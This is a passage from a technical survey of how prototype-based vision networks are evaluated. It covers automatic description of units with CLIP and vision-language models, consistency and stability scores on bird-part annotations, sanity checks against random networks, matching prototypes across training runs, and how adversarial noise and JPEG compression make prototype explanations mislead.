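*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes a unit without captions, using a collection of images, a list of words, and CLIP. CLIP scores every image against every word, and the method records how strongly the unit responds to each image. It then picks the word whose CLIP scores best match the unit's responses. For a prototype, the similarity scores between the prototype and each image replace the unit's responses.

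The choice of matching measure makes a large difference. Plain cosine similarity between the two lists of scores worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. A better measure starts from the set *B* of images that activate the unit most, and scores each word *t* by

$$\log p(t\mid B)-\lambda\log p(t).$$

The first term is high if the word fits the images in *B*. The second penalises words that fit images in general, and λ sets the size of the penalty. "Animal" fits a set of zebra pictures, but its score drops because it also fits many other pictures. Oikarinen and Weng got their best results from a version in which images can belong to *B* to varying degrees.

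CLIP-Dissect labelled every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes, but it can only choose labels from a given word list. Oikarinen and Weng tested different lists on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each unit stands for a known category. The similarity between the chosen word and the category's name was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 common English words, and 0.97 with ImageNet's own category names. A list of single words also lacks phrases such as "striped animal on grassland".

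### Asking a vision-language model

Many recent pipelines show the top examples to a model that reads both images and text. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), the pipeline collects up to five inputs that most strongly activate a feature and prompts the model to complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". The model then judges whether the description fits further inputs, which include both held-out inputs that activate the feature and random ones. In early results, adding heatmaps to the examples typically raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy explained below, by about 0.2.

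The prompt requires a specific answer with no hedging, so the model has no way to output that the examples have nothing in common. A prompt for describing prototypes should allow that answer.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single guess with a search. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the program measures how strongly they activate the unit. The language model then receives the scores so far and proposes another concept. After ten rounds, it also proposes a broader concept covering the three best. For one unit, the search began with "pool table" and ended with "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly.

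### Teaching people and retrieving images

A good description lets someone predict which images belong to the prototype. One test is to mark which existing images fit the description and compare the marks with the network's assignments. Another is to retrieve or generate images from the description and check whether the network assigns them to the prototype.

Laina and colleagues first tested their automatic captions on people, using the same two-image questions as for human-written descriptions. Averaged over the seven purity bands, people who read the captions of SeLa's clusters were right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.9 percent for human descriptions. For MoCo, the figures were 93.9 and 94.3 percent. The captions did worst in SeLa's lowest band, with 78.7 percent compared with 84.2 percent for human descriptions, perhaps because a captioning model can name the objects in a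 blurry photograph without mentioning the blur.

They then used each SeLa caption as an image search query, took ten results, and had SeLa assign them to its 3,000 clusters. Only 7.9 percent of the images landed in the cluster that the caption described. But 91.2 percent passed a two-way comparison, meaning SeLa gave the image a higher probability of belonging to that cluster than it gave an image retrieved for another cluster.

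The figures differ so much mainly because finding the exact cluster is far harder than the two-way comparison. Guessing would be right half the time there but only once in 3,000 times for the exact cluster, so 7.9 percent is about 240 times the chance level. The searches also returned about 30,000 images in all, so an image that scores higher than 91 percent of those retrieved for other clusters still scores below some 2,600 of them.

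SeLa also has three times as many clusters as ImageNet has categories. If zebras fill three clusters of equal size and the caption just says "zebra", we would expect only about a third of the retrieved zebras to land in the right cluster. Nearly all of them will still score higher for that cluster than an image of a teapot. The captions usually get the subject right, as the high figure shows, but they rarely single out one cluster, which is why the other figure is low.

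The baselines make the 91 percent less impressive. Searching with a random image from the cluster instead of a caption gave 82.5 percent on the two-way comparison and 4.8 percent for the exact cluster. The exact test also showed a gap between hand-written descriptions and automatic captions that was mostly hidden in the questions to people. For the clusters in the human study, hand-written descriptions led to the right cluster 18.4 percent of the time and automatic captions 12.6 percent.

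### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Many scores do not fall when a description is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 scores on units paired with a concept that fits them. It deleted half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, and added as many false labels as there were true ones to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table gives the share of units for which each score fell, and how well each score separates right from wrong descriptions when the unit's meaning is known.

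| Score | Falls if too narrow (%) | Falls if too broad (%) | Separates right from wrong (1 = perfectly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all inputs | 99 | 100 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 94 | 100 | 0.81 |
| Share of top inputs that fit the description | 99 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Correlation over top inputs and random inputs | 88 | 60 | 0.66 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without | 60 | 99 | 0.70 |

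Only five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Even a sound score can fail if the test images are badly chosen. Let *a* be the share of the cluster's images that fit the description, and *b* the share of all fitting images that are in the cluster. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Suppose a collection of 100,000 images has 100 zebras and 100 tigers, the cluster contains exactly the zebras, and the description is "striped animal". Every image in the cluster fits the description, so *a* = 1, but half of the striped animals are tigers outside the cluster, so *b* = 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. A typical test would compare 50 images from the cluster with 50 random others. Only about one such test in twenty would include a tiger, so the measured F1 would nearly always be 1. *Multimodal Model Diffing* also uses random inputs,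 so it could make the same error. Adding look-alikes, such as tigers, to the test would reveal the error.

Tests that generate images from a description can miss that the description is too narrow. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for descriptions of single units, compares a unit's activation on images generated from the description with its activation on photographs of random concepts. For a prototype that responds to all zebras, "zebra in snow" would pass easily, because every generated image shows a zebra and none shows the zebras on grassland that the description leaves out.

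The results for DINOv3 in *LINE* suggest that a description can score well while covering only a small part of what activates a unit. Averaged over 100 units, an image generated from LINE's description activated the unit more than a control image did 94 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for CLIP-Dissect. But Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the correlation between a unit's activation and SigLIP's rating of how well each image fits the description was only about 0.03 for LINE and 0.01 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE can do this because it searches for words whose generated images activate the unit strongly, which is close to what *CoSy* measures. The units are also single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, and no short description would correlate well with a neuron like that. A learned prototype might do better, but the benchmark didn't include any.

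### How well automatic scores agree with people

Oikarinen and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings for CLIP-Dissect and four other ways of describing units. Linear Explanations, in the simple form used here, picks the concept whose SigLIP scores best predict a unit's activation over its whole range. INVERT picks the dataset category that best matches the unit. Describe-and-Dissect captions the images that activate the unit most and has a language model summarise the captions. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test possible descriptions.

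For each description, people marked which of 90 images showed the concept. The study covered 100 units in each of two networks trained on ImageNet labels. The table gives the correlation between the units' activations and the presence of the concept, as judged by SigLIP and by people.

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | Vision transformer, SigLIP | Vision transformer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
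| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

SigLIP scores and human judgments put the methods in the same order for the vision transformer. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranks fourth by SigLIP score and second by human judgment, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect is within the margin of error. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that SigLIP scoring is reliable. The evidence supports using it to compare methods by their averages, but gives little indication of whether SigLIP scores match human judgments of individual descriptions.

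The study also reports a second set of human results, which agree more closely with SigLIP. The method for combining the raters' answers in this set starts from SigLIP's guess, so some of the agreement comes from SigLIP itself.

All the correlations are low, partly because the raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time, which matters a lot for rare concepts. The two methods that use large language models did no better overall than simpler ones, even though MAIA cost between 65 and 116 dollars per hundred units. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods look only at the top images and so produce descriptions that are too specific. Current models are much stronger than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that MAIA used, but a stronger model given only the top images would still have no evidence about the rest of the cluster.

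### When the judge shares the network's habits

The model that scores a description may make the same mistakes as the network under test. If both confuse striped deckchairs with zebras, the scoring model will count the deckchairs in the cluster as zebras, and the description "zebra" will score well.

In the human study by Colin and colleagues, CLIP both scored the plausibility of people's descriptions and was one of the networks tested, which could have affected the comparison between networks. Among the four networks trained without ImageNet's labels, CLIP came first on plausibility but third on agreement between people's descriptions, which a text-only model measured. The gaps are small, and scores from six other image-and-text models correlated with CLIP's at 0.74 to 0.94, so the choice of judge probably didn't decide the main results. But models trained on similar pictures and captions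 may share biases, which agreement among them can't rule out. Having people check a sample of the judge's decisions is a better safeguard.

### High scores from random networks

Descriptions can also score well when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used each model after training, before training, and with randomised weights. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector.

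A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described 100 directions sampled from each autoencoder, basing each description on text that activated the direction. The same model then saw passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether the direction had activated on those words. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance.

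Many directions in the random models responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "tasks", because even a random network gives the same word a similar vector each time. These directions are easy to describe. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these directions still had accurate descriptions. The average score didn't reflect this difference.

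The finding is weaker for small models. Heap and colleagues note that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated trained from random one-layer language models. In their own experiments, the random versions of the smallest models also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. They argue that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra.

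Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. In another, the weights that determine when a direction is active stayed random.

GPT-4o-mini described 200 directions from each version of the autoencoder, and another copy of it used the descriptions to predict which of 100 passages would activate each direction. Half of the passages activated the direction, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their starting points. With random activation weights, only about 30 percent of the directions scored above 0.7.

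The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because a description predicts when a direction is active, and the autoencoder that scored 0.88 could learn when to activate each direction. The version with random activation weights is the closer counterpart to random prototypes on a trained encoder. It did much worse, though nearly a third of its directions still had fairly accurate descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of autoencoders. The fully trained versions also reconstructed the original vectors better in all 30 of their comparisons.

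Both sets of scores come from language models. For images, Korznikov and colleagues only compared example pictures for trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. Some trained directions had clearer themes in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

Researchers who describe prototypes by machine can run the same controls, for much the same reason that probes need control tasks. The program should also describe clusters around random vectors in the trained encoder's space and clusters from an untrained encoder. In an untrained image network, the counterpart of a single-word direction might be a colour. The description "blue pictures" would score highly on a cluster of mostly blue photographs, so it helps to report how well colour alone predicts the cluster.

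## Checking consistency across images, disturbances and training runs

Describing a prototype as "a bird's crown" implies that it marks the crown in nearly every picture of that bird, and still does when the picture is slightly grainy. If each bird's parts are already labelled, a program can check both. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, turned these checks into two scores for part-prototype classifiers such as ProtoPNet. The scores need some changes to suit self-supervised prototypes, and neither measures whether the same prototype reappears after retraining.

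### Two scores for part prototypes

The scores use CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its annotations give the locations of 15 body parts, such as the crown, beak, nape, tail and right wing. For one prototype and one photograph, the program enlarges the similarity map to the size of the photograph, finds the map's highest point, and centres a 72-by-72-pixel box there. It then makes a list *o* of 15 numbers, with a 1 for each part inside the box and a 0 for each part outside it.

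The program repeats this for all test photographs *I* of the species that prototype *j* belongs to, and averages the lists:

$$a_j=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I} o_j(x).$$

The prototype counts as consistent if at least one of the 15 averages reaches 0.8. The consistency score of a model with *M* prototypes is the share that pass:

$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\max_i a_{j,i}\ge 0.8\},$$

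where **1**{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a species has ten test photographs, and a prototype's box contains the crown in seven of them and the right wing in five. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, so the prototype fails.

Some parts are hidden in some photographs, so Huang and colleagues divide each part's count by the number of photographs in which it is visible, as they explain in the supplement. If the crown is hidden in two of the ten photographs, its average is 7/8, or 0.875, and the prototype now passes.

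The stability score repeats the procedure after adding random noise ξ to each photograph. It measures how often the list stays the same:

$$S_{\text{sta}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I}\mathbf{1}\{o_j(x)=o_j(x+\xi)\}.$$

All 15 entries have to match, so a photograph counts as a change if the box held the crown, forehead and beak before the noise but only the crown and forehead afterwards. Hoffmann and colleagues had already shown that slight disturbances can move a prototype to a different part of the bird.

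### The first benchmark

Huang and colleagues scored their own model and five existing ones, each with five convolutional encoders. Among the existing models, ProtoPool shares prototypes between species. Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can shift relative to one another. TesNet adds training penalties that shape the representation space, including one that keeps prototypes distinct.

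| Model | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

More than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed with every encoder, although the model was known for galleries in which each prototype seemed to show one part.

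Huang and colleagues improved on this with two changes. Their model counts each prototype only towards its own species, so a prototype for the wing of one sparrow species can also match the nearly identical wing of another. They also train the deepest layer to copy the spatial layout of an early layer, because deep layers can lose information about where things are in the photograph. With one of the encoders, the first change raised consistency from 52.9 to 67.5 percent, and the second raised it to 70.6.

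As the second change also shows, both scores assume that the peak in the encoder's grid corresponds to the part of the photograph that caused it. If it doesn't, the box is in the wrong place.

Stability scores depend heavily on the type of disturbance. When Huang and colleagues replaced random noise with noise computed to move the peaks, ProtoPNet's score with the same encoder fell from 53.8 to 26.2 percent, and their own model's fell from 72.1 to 60.8 percent. The models' ranking barely changed.

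### What a passing score can hide

The box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, and the photographs are cropped to the bird, so a single box can contain the beak, an eye and the forehead. A prototype that peaks on the beak in one photograph and on the eye in the next may pass, because both parts are in the box each time. A prototype that passes keeps to one region of the bird, but that region may be larger than any of the 15 parts.

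A smaller box would separate neighbouring parts but could miss the correct one. The annotations mark each part with a point, and a peak at the tip of a wing may be far from the wing's point. Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues make a related criticism of the models in *Beyond Patches*, arguing that small fixed patches can't capture concepts that cover a larger region.

The box also has to be larger for larger images. *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-layer Concepts* (2025) applies these scores to DINOv2 with images 518 pixels wide, and a 72-pixel box would cover only 2 percent of an image that size.

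The threshold of 0.8 turns small differences into a pass or a fail. CUB has 5,794 test photographs, or about 29 per species, so a part that is always visible has to be in the box in at least 24 of them. A prototype with a true rate of 75 percent will still pass about 23 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 85 percent will fail about 26 percent of the time. These errors partly cancel in the average for a model with 2,000 prototypes, but they matter for a claim about one prototype, so it is better to report the rate itself in that case.

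The correction for hidden parts makes this worse. A part visible in only two of a species' photographs reaches 100 percent if the box contains it both times, and one such part is enough for the prototype to pass.

A box that always sits in the centre of the photograph is a tougher comparison than a box in a random place, which would almost never pass. Since the photographs are cropped to the bird, the centre will often fall on the same part of the body. If the central box passes for some species, a prototype that passes for those species may have learned only "the middle of the bird".

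The stability score has a more serious flaw, because a photograph counts as stable whenever the lists of parts in the box before and after the noise match, even if both are empty. A prototype that always marks the sky would therefore be perfectly stable. Papers should report stability only for photographs where the box contained a part before the noise was added, or at least report it together with consistency.

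A prototype can get a low consistency score even when people would recognise its concept at once. One that responds to red feathers may mark the throat in one photograph and the wing in another. A patch prototype for zebra stripes may mark the neck, the flank or a leg. A low score is therefore evidence against the claim that a prototype stands for a particular part, but not against the claim that it stands for a colour or texture.

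The annotations also omit some parts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found a concept for ships' masts, which its annotated dataset doesn't mark, and one for the blaze on a dog's face, which is finer than any part the dataset marks.

### Scores since the first benchmark

In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) retrained the earlier models with self-supervised encoders. They added a distinctiveness score, which is 100 percent minus the average overlap between the boxes of prototypes for the same species. The table shows their results with DINOv2 and five prototypes per species.

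| Model | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Distinctiveness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3 | 63.8 | 12.0 | 88.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8 | 80.4 | 10.3 | 88.1 |
| ProtoPool | 29.3 | 57.5 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| TesNet | 58.6 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 90.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 67.8 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 66.4 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 90.8 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than in the first benchmark, but its consistency dropped almost to zero. Huang and colleagues had found that more accurate models generally scored higher on consistency, but that pattern did not hold when the encoder changed. In the examples Zhu and colleagues show, ProtoPNet's heatmaps are scattered over the background. Deformable ProtoPNet had the second-highest stability but almost no consistency, as one would expect if many of its boxes contain no part of the bird.

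Distinctiveness matters because a model can reach high consistency with prototypes that mark the same place. With three prototypes per species instead of five, the model by Huang and colleagues had a consistency of 67.8 percent but a distinctiveness of only 25.7. The boxes for a species overlapped by about 74 percent on average, so its three prototypes mostly marked the same place.

The most relevant result for self-supervised networks comes from the version of Zhu and colleagues' method that leaves DINOv2 unchanged. They removed background patches, divided each species' remaining patch vectors into five clusters of roughly equal size, and used the cluster averages as prototypes. Of these prototypes, 63.7 percent were consistent, nearly as many as after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that DINOv2 gives similar vectors to patches from the same part of a bird, but the species labels and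 the removal of the background both helped. When the background patches stayed in, the full method's consistency fell from 66.4 to 28.4 percent. DINOv2's own patch prototypes were trained without species labels or background removal.

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, extract part prototypes from an ordinary classifier trained without them. They split the classifier's weights for each species into a few vectors that add up to the original. Consistency ranged from 49.7 to 65.2 percent over the five encoders of the first benchmark, lower than the best model by Huang and colleagues with every encoder. Stability was higher than that model's with four of the five encoders, reaching 82.8 percent.

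The newest comparison is in *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), which reports 50.5 percent consistency and 75.9 percent stability for its own model. In its table, LucidPPN (2025) has the highest consistency, at 71.2 percent, and PIP-Net (2023) has the highest stability, at 89.7 percent. LucidPPN used a separate network to help find object parts. The table reuses published figures where they exist, so the encoders differ, and it omits TesNet and the model by Huang and colleagues.

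On these figures, the best consistency is still the 72.0 percent from the first benchmark, while the best stability has risen from about 72 to 90 percent. PIP-Net is probably stable because its training pushes two altered views of a patch towards the same prototype, much as self-supervised methods do, and the stability test measures something similar. Instability is still a problem for the family as a whole. In *PINet*, Shin, Bae and colleagues (2026) describe part-prototype explanations as often sensitive to subtle changes in the input.

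Carretero and colleagues also removed two components of their model, one that makes prototypes compete for each position and one that ties each prototype to a single place. Consistency and stability each fell by more than ten points, but accuracy fell by only 0.6, so comparing the two versions by accuracy alone would largely miss the difference.

Scores with the same name may measure different things in different papers. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, report low consistency for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, and conclude that these models' prototypes tend to cover several parts. But the consistency formula, as printed, averages over the parts instead of taking the highest value. If it averages over all 15 parts, a prototype that always marks only the tail would score 1/15, or about 7 percent.

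### Adapting the scores to self-supervised prototypes

A self-supervised prototype isn't assigned to a species, so the researcher has to decide which images to test it on. ProtoTree raised the same problem because its prototypes are shared between species. Huang and colleagues scored each one on the 30 images that activated it most, which is convenient but inflates the consistency score. A random sample from the prototype's cluster gives a fairer estimate, and comparing it with a second sample from the images that activate the prototype most shows how quickly consistency declines as activation falls.

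For a patch prototype, the remaining steps work as before if the images have part labels. PartImageNet labels parts in 158 ImageNet categories, so the images need not be of birds. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset with precise part annotations. With these annotations, researchers can check exactly which part a peak falls on without drawing a box, but results on synthetic birds may not hold for photographs.

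The base rate matters more without species labels. If a prototype's box contains a head in 80 percent of its images, that means little if a box of the same size, placed at random on the animal, contains a head in 70 percent of them. The researcher should report both figures.

Without part labels, another network can judge whether the marked regions look alike. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do this with DINOv2. For each image *x*, they average DINOv2's features over the image, weighted by the concept's heatmap, to get a vector *e*<sub>x</sub>. They then compare every pair of images:

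$$\text{consistency}=\sum_{x\ne y} s_x s_y\cos(e_x,e_y),$$

where *s*<sub>x</sub> is image *x*'s share of the concept's total activation. Finally, they subtract the value for a "concept" with random heatmaps. The average was 0.37 for concepts from their sparse autoencoders and 0.09 for the individual channels of the same type of network. In a study with 38 volunteers, people also rated the autoencoder concepts as much easier to interpret.

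This formula slightly penalises rare concepts. The shares add up to one, but the formula leaves out each image's comparison with itself, so a concept equally active in *n* images can score at most 1 − 1/*n*. That limit is 0.8 for five images and 0.99 for a hundred. Dividing by the total weight of the pairs, 1 − Σ*s*<sub>x</sub>², removes the penalty.

A bigger concern, as with machine-written descriptions, is that the model used as a judge may share the network's biases. DINOv2 shouldn't be used to judge its own prototypes, because they group regions that it already represents as similar.

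A whole-image prototype has no peak, but its stability is easy to define. It is the share of images in the cluster that stay there after the disturbance:

$$\text{stability}_k=\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{x\in C_k}\mathbf{1}\{c(x+\xi)=k\},$$

where *C*<sub>k</sub> is the cluster of prototype *k* and *c*(*x*) is the cluster of image *x*. A move to a near-copy of the prototype should count as staying.

The disturbance should differ from the changes used in training. SwAV and DINO learn to give recoloured crops the same assignment, so a test with recoloured crops mostly measures whether the training worked. JPEG compression is a better choice. The disturbance should also leave the concept intact. Blurring a sharp photograph ought to move it into a cluster of blurry photographs, so that move should not count as instability.

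### Matching prototypes between training runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings can differ in their random seed, which determines the network's initial weights, the order of the images and how they are cropped. If a zebra prototype appears in one run but not in the next, its appearance depended partly on the seed.

To compare prototypes from two training runs, the researcher has both networks sort the same held-out images into clusters, then computes the overlap (intersection over union) of each pair of clusters *A* and *B*, one from each run. Comparing the prototype vectors directly would not work, because the second network may arrange the images in the same way but along different axes, and then the two zebra vectors would look unrelated.

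A reasonable rule is to count a prototype as recurring if its cluster has an overlap above 0.5 with some cluster in the other run. This rule makes the matching one-to-one. If cluster *A* from the first run and cluster *B* from the second have an overlap above 0.5, their shared images make up more than half of the union and so more than half of *A*. The second run's clusters share no images with each other, so only one of them can contain more than half of *A*. The same holds in the other direction. With a lower threshold, a cluster could have several partners, and the researcher would need an assignment algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total overlap.

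With invented numbers, three clusters from the first run might compare like this:

| First run | Closest cluster in the second run | Shared images | Images in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras (100) | Zebras (90) | 80 | 110 | 0.73 |
| Volleyball (60) | Indoor volleyball (35) | 35 | 60 | 0.58 |
| Animals on grassland (120) | Antelopes (70) | 50 | 140 | 0.36 |

Two of the three prototypes recur. The researcher should first merge near-identical prototypes, then report the share that recurs for each run separately, because the runs may end up with different numbers of distinct prototypes.

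Under this rule, a prototype can fail to count as recurring because another run splits its cluster. If the first run puts 100 zebras in one cluster and the second divides them evenly between two pure clusters, the overlap with each is exactly 0.5, so the zebra prototype doesn't count as recurring, even though both runs separate zebras from everything else. Listing the unmatched clusters that lie almost entirely inside a cluster from the other run would reveal such cases.

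For prototypes that come from k-means, repeating only the clustering, with the encoder unchanged, also helps. If a zebra cluster disappears in the repeat, the instability comes from k-means rather than the network.

### How much changes from run to run

Average scores can be steady across runs. When Huang and colleagues combined classifiers trained with different seeds, consistency was 56.9 percent for a single model, 56.7 percent for three and 57.0 percent for five. About the same share of prototypes passes each time, but the prototypes that pass could be entirely different.

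The number of prototypes in use can vary widely between training runs. Schlinge and colleagues trained PIP-Net four times on NICO, a set of animal photographs in varied surroundings. Accuracy averaged 91.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but the number of prototypes the classifier used averaged 214 with a standard deviation of 137. Many prototypes in the runs that used more of them therefore can't have a one-to-one match in the runs that used fewer. The four runs also used different subsets of the training images, so the random seed isn't the only possible cause.

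Sparse autoencoders vary between runs too. Only about half of DINOv3's directions recurred when Colin and colleagues retrained the autoencoder, and retraining the encoder as well could lower that share. Such instability has prompted new designs, such as the archetypal sparse autoencoder that Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed in 2025.

None of these figures measures what share of SwAV's or DINO's own prototypes would recur in another training run. DeepCluster's clusters kept changing even within a single run, so there is little reason to expect a high share.

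### Recurrence and human meaning

A prototype can recur across training runs without matching any concept that people would care about or notice. Every run uses the same photographs and architecture, and both can produce the same artifacts each time. The DINOv3 clusters that tracked the top and bottom of the picture regardless of content could well return with a new seed, and so could a cluster based on a camera's noise pattern. K-means on raw pixels would probably separate dark pictures from bright ones in much the same way every time.

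A prototype can also match a concept perfectly in one training run and never reappear in another. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and a network has two prototypes. One run may sort the items by colour and another by shape. The "red" and "square" clusters both match easily recognisable concepts, but they share a quarter of all the items and together contain three quarters, so their overlap is 1/3 and neither recurs in the other run.

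Real networks have many more of these choices, such as whether to divide zebras by pose or by distance. The study by Colin and colleagues offers some evidence that whether a direction recurs is largely separate from whether people understand it, since people's scores at pointing to active areas barely changed when only the recurring directions counted.

Whether a prototype must recur across training runs depends on the claim. "Prototype 17 in this saved network matches 'zebra'" can be true even if no other run produces such a prototype. But "DINO learns a prototype for zebras" is a claim about the training method, so it needs evidence from more than one trained network.

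## When prototype explanations mislead

ProtoPNet and similar models explain a decision by showing each prototype's picture beside the region of the new photograph that matched it best. The network may have matched the two for some reason other than the visual similarity a reader would naturally assume, even if the prototype shows something everyone recognises. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from classifiers trained with labels, and only part of it applies to self-supervised networks like SwAV and DINO.

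### Similar to the network but not to a person

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that for a prototype explanation to work, two patches must have similar vectors in the network if and only if they look similar to a person. When one person explains a decision to another by pointing to a resemblance, both have to see the same resemblance. If the network's similarity rests on something else, the person would have to interpret the encoder's vectors directly, which nobody can do. They tested both directions of the condition with ProtoPNets trained on photographs of 200 bird species.

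In one direction, patches that are similar to the network should also look similar to people. To break this, they took photographs that the network classified correctly, such as one in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head. They then searched for slight noise δ that would move the match to the stomach:

$$\max_{\delta}\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{k\in B}\, s_k(x+\delta)-\operatorname*{mean}_{k\in A}\, s_k(x+\delta)\Big)\quad\text{with every } |\delta_i|\le \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

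Here *s*<sub>k</sub> is the prototype's similarity score at position *k* of the encoder's grid, *A* is the set of positions on the head, and *B* is the set on the stomach. The limit on δ is about 3 percent of the range from black to white, too little for people to notice. With the noise added, the head prototype matched the stomach with a very high score, and the predicted species stayed the same.

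In a wider test on 200 photographs, the researchers tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes elsewhere. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5 percent of the photographs for one encoder and 93 percent for another. The success rate for a single prototype could be much lower.

Conversely, the network should treat patches that look alike to people as similar. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in a photograph. They compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen if the photographs came from two sources. They then gave the network compressed and original versions of the same test photograph. In their examples, the score of the best-matching prototype was much lower for the original, although the two versions look nearly identical.

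The paper gives examples of this fall but no average, so the accuracy figures are better evidence.

| Encoder | Ordinary training, original test images (%) | Half the species compressed, test images compressed the same way (%) | Half the species compressed, original test images (%) | Random compression in training, original test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 |
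| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 |

The two middle columns come from the same networks and differ only in the test images of the 100 compressed species. If these networks classify about 80 percent of the images of the other species correctly, those images contribute 40 points to the third column. That leaves only about 5 to 10 points for the species learned from compressed images, so the networks recognised between a tenth and a fifth of those birds. They had relied on compression to narrow the choice to one half of the species, but the prototypes showed pieces of birds, and nothing in the explanation indicated this.

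I find the JPEG result more worrying than the noise result. Cameras don't produce noise computed to move a head prototype's match to a stomach, so the noise experiment refutes the two-way condition but is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Datasets assembled from several sources are common, however, and their images may be compressed differently. Hoffmann and colleagues add that people easily spot an absurd match on a bird but may miss one in a medical scan.

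The remedies also differ in how much they reduce accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two ProtoPNets on images with adversarial noise, computed to make the network fail. The share of photographs with a movable match fell from 99.5 to 34 percent for ResNet-18 and from 93 to 27 percent for ResNet-34. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 percent and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent, respectively, which few users would accept. Compressing each training image with a probability of one half lowered accuracy by at most two points (last column). The prototype scores then changed much less between the two versions of a photograph, though the problem didn't disappear.

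A researcher can check for this failure by re-saving all the test images at one compression quality and seeing whether the best-matching prototypes change. If they do, the network is responding partly to something the prototype pictures don't show.

### A clear prototype with an unlike match

Mismatches occur in unaltered photographs as well as in noisy or compressed ones. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked crowd workers whether a prototype makes sense and whether it looks like the region it matched. They also showed workers the network's ten strongest matches and asked which class it had chosen. They trained six part-prototype classifiers on birds, on cars, and on seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. One of the six, SPARROW, adds penalties that keep prototypes distinct and narrow in meaning.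 They compared these classifiers with ACE, which cuts images into segments and clusters the vectors that an ordinary classifier produces for those segments.

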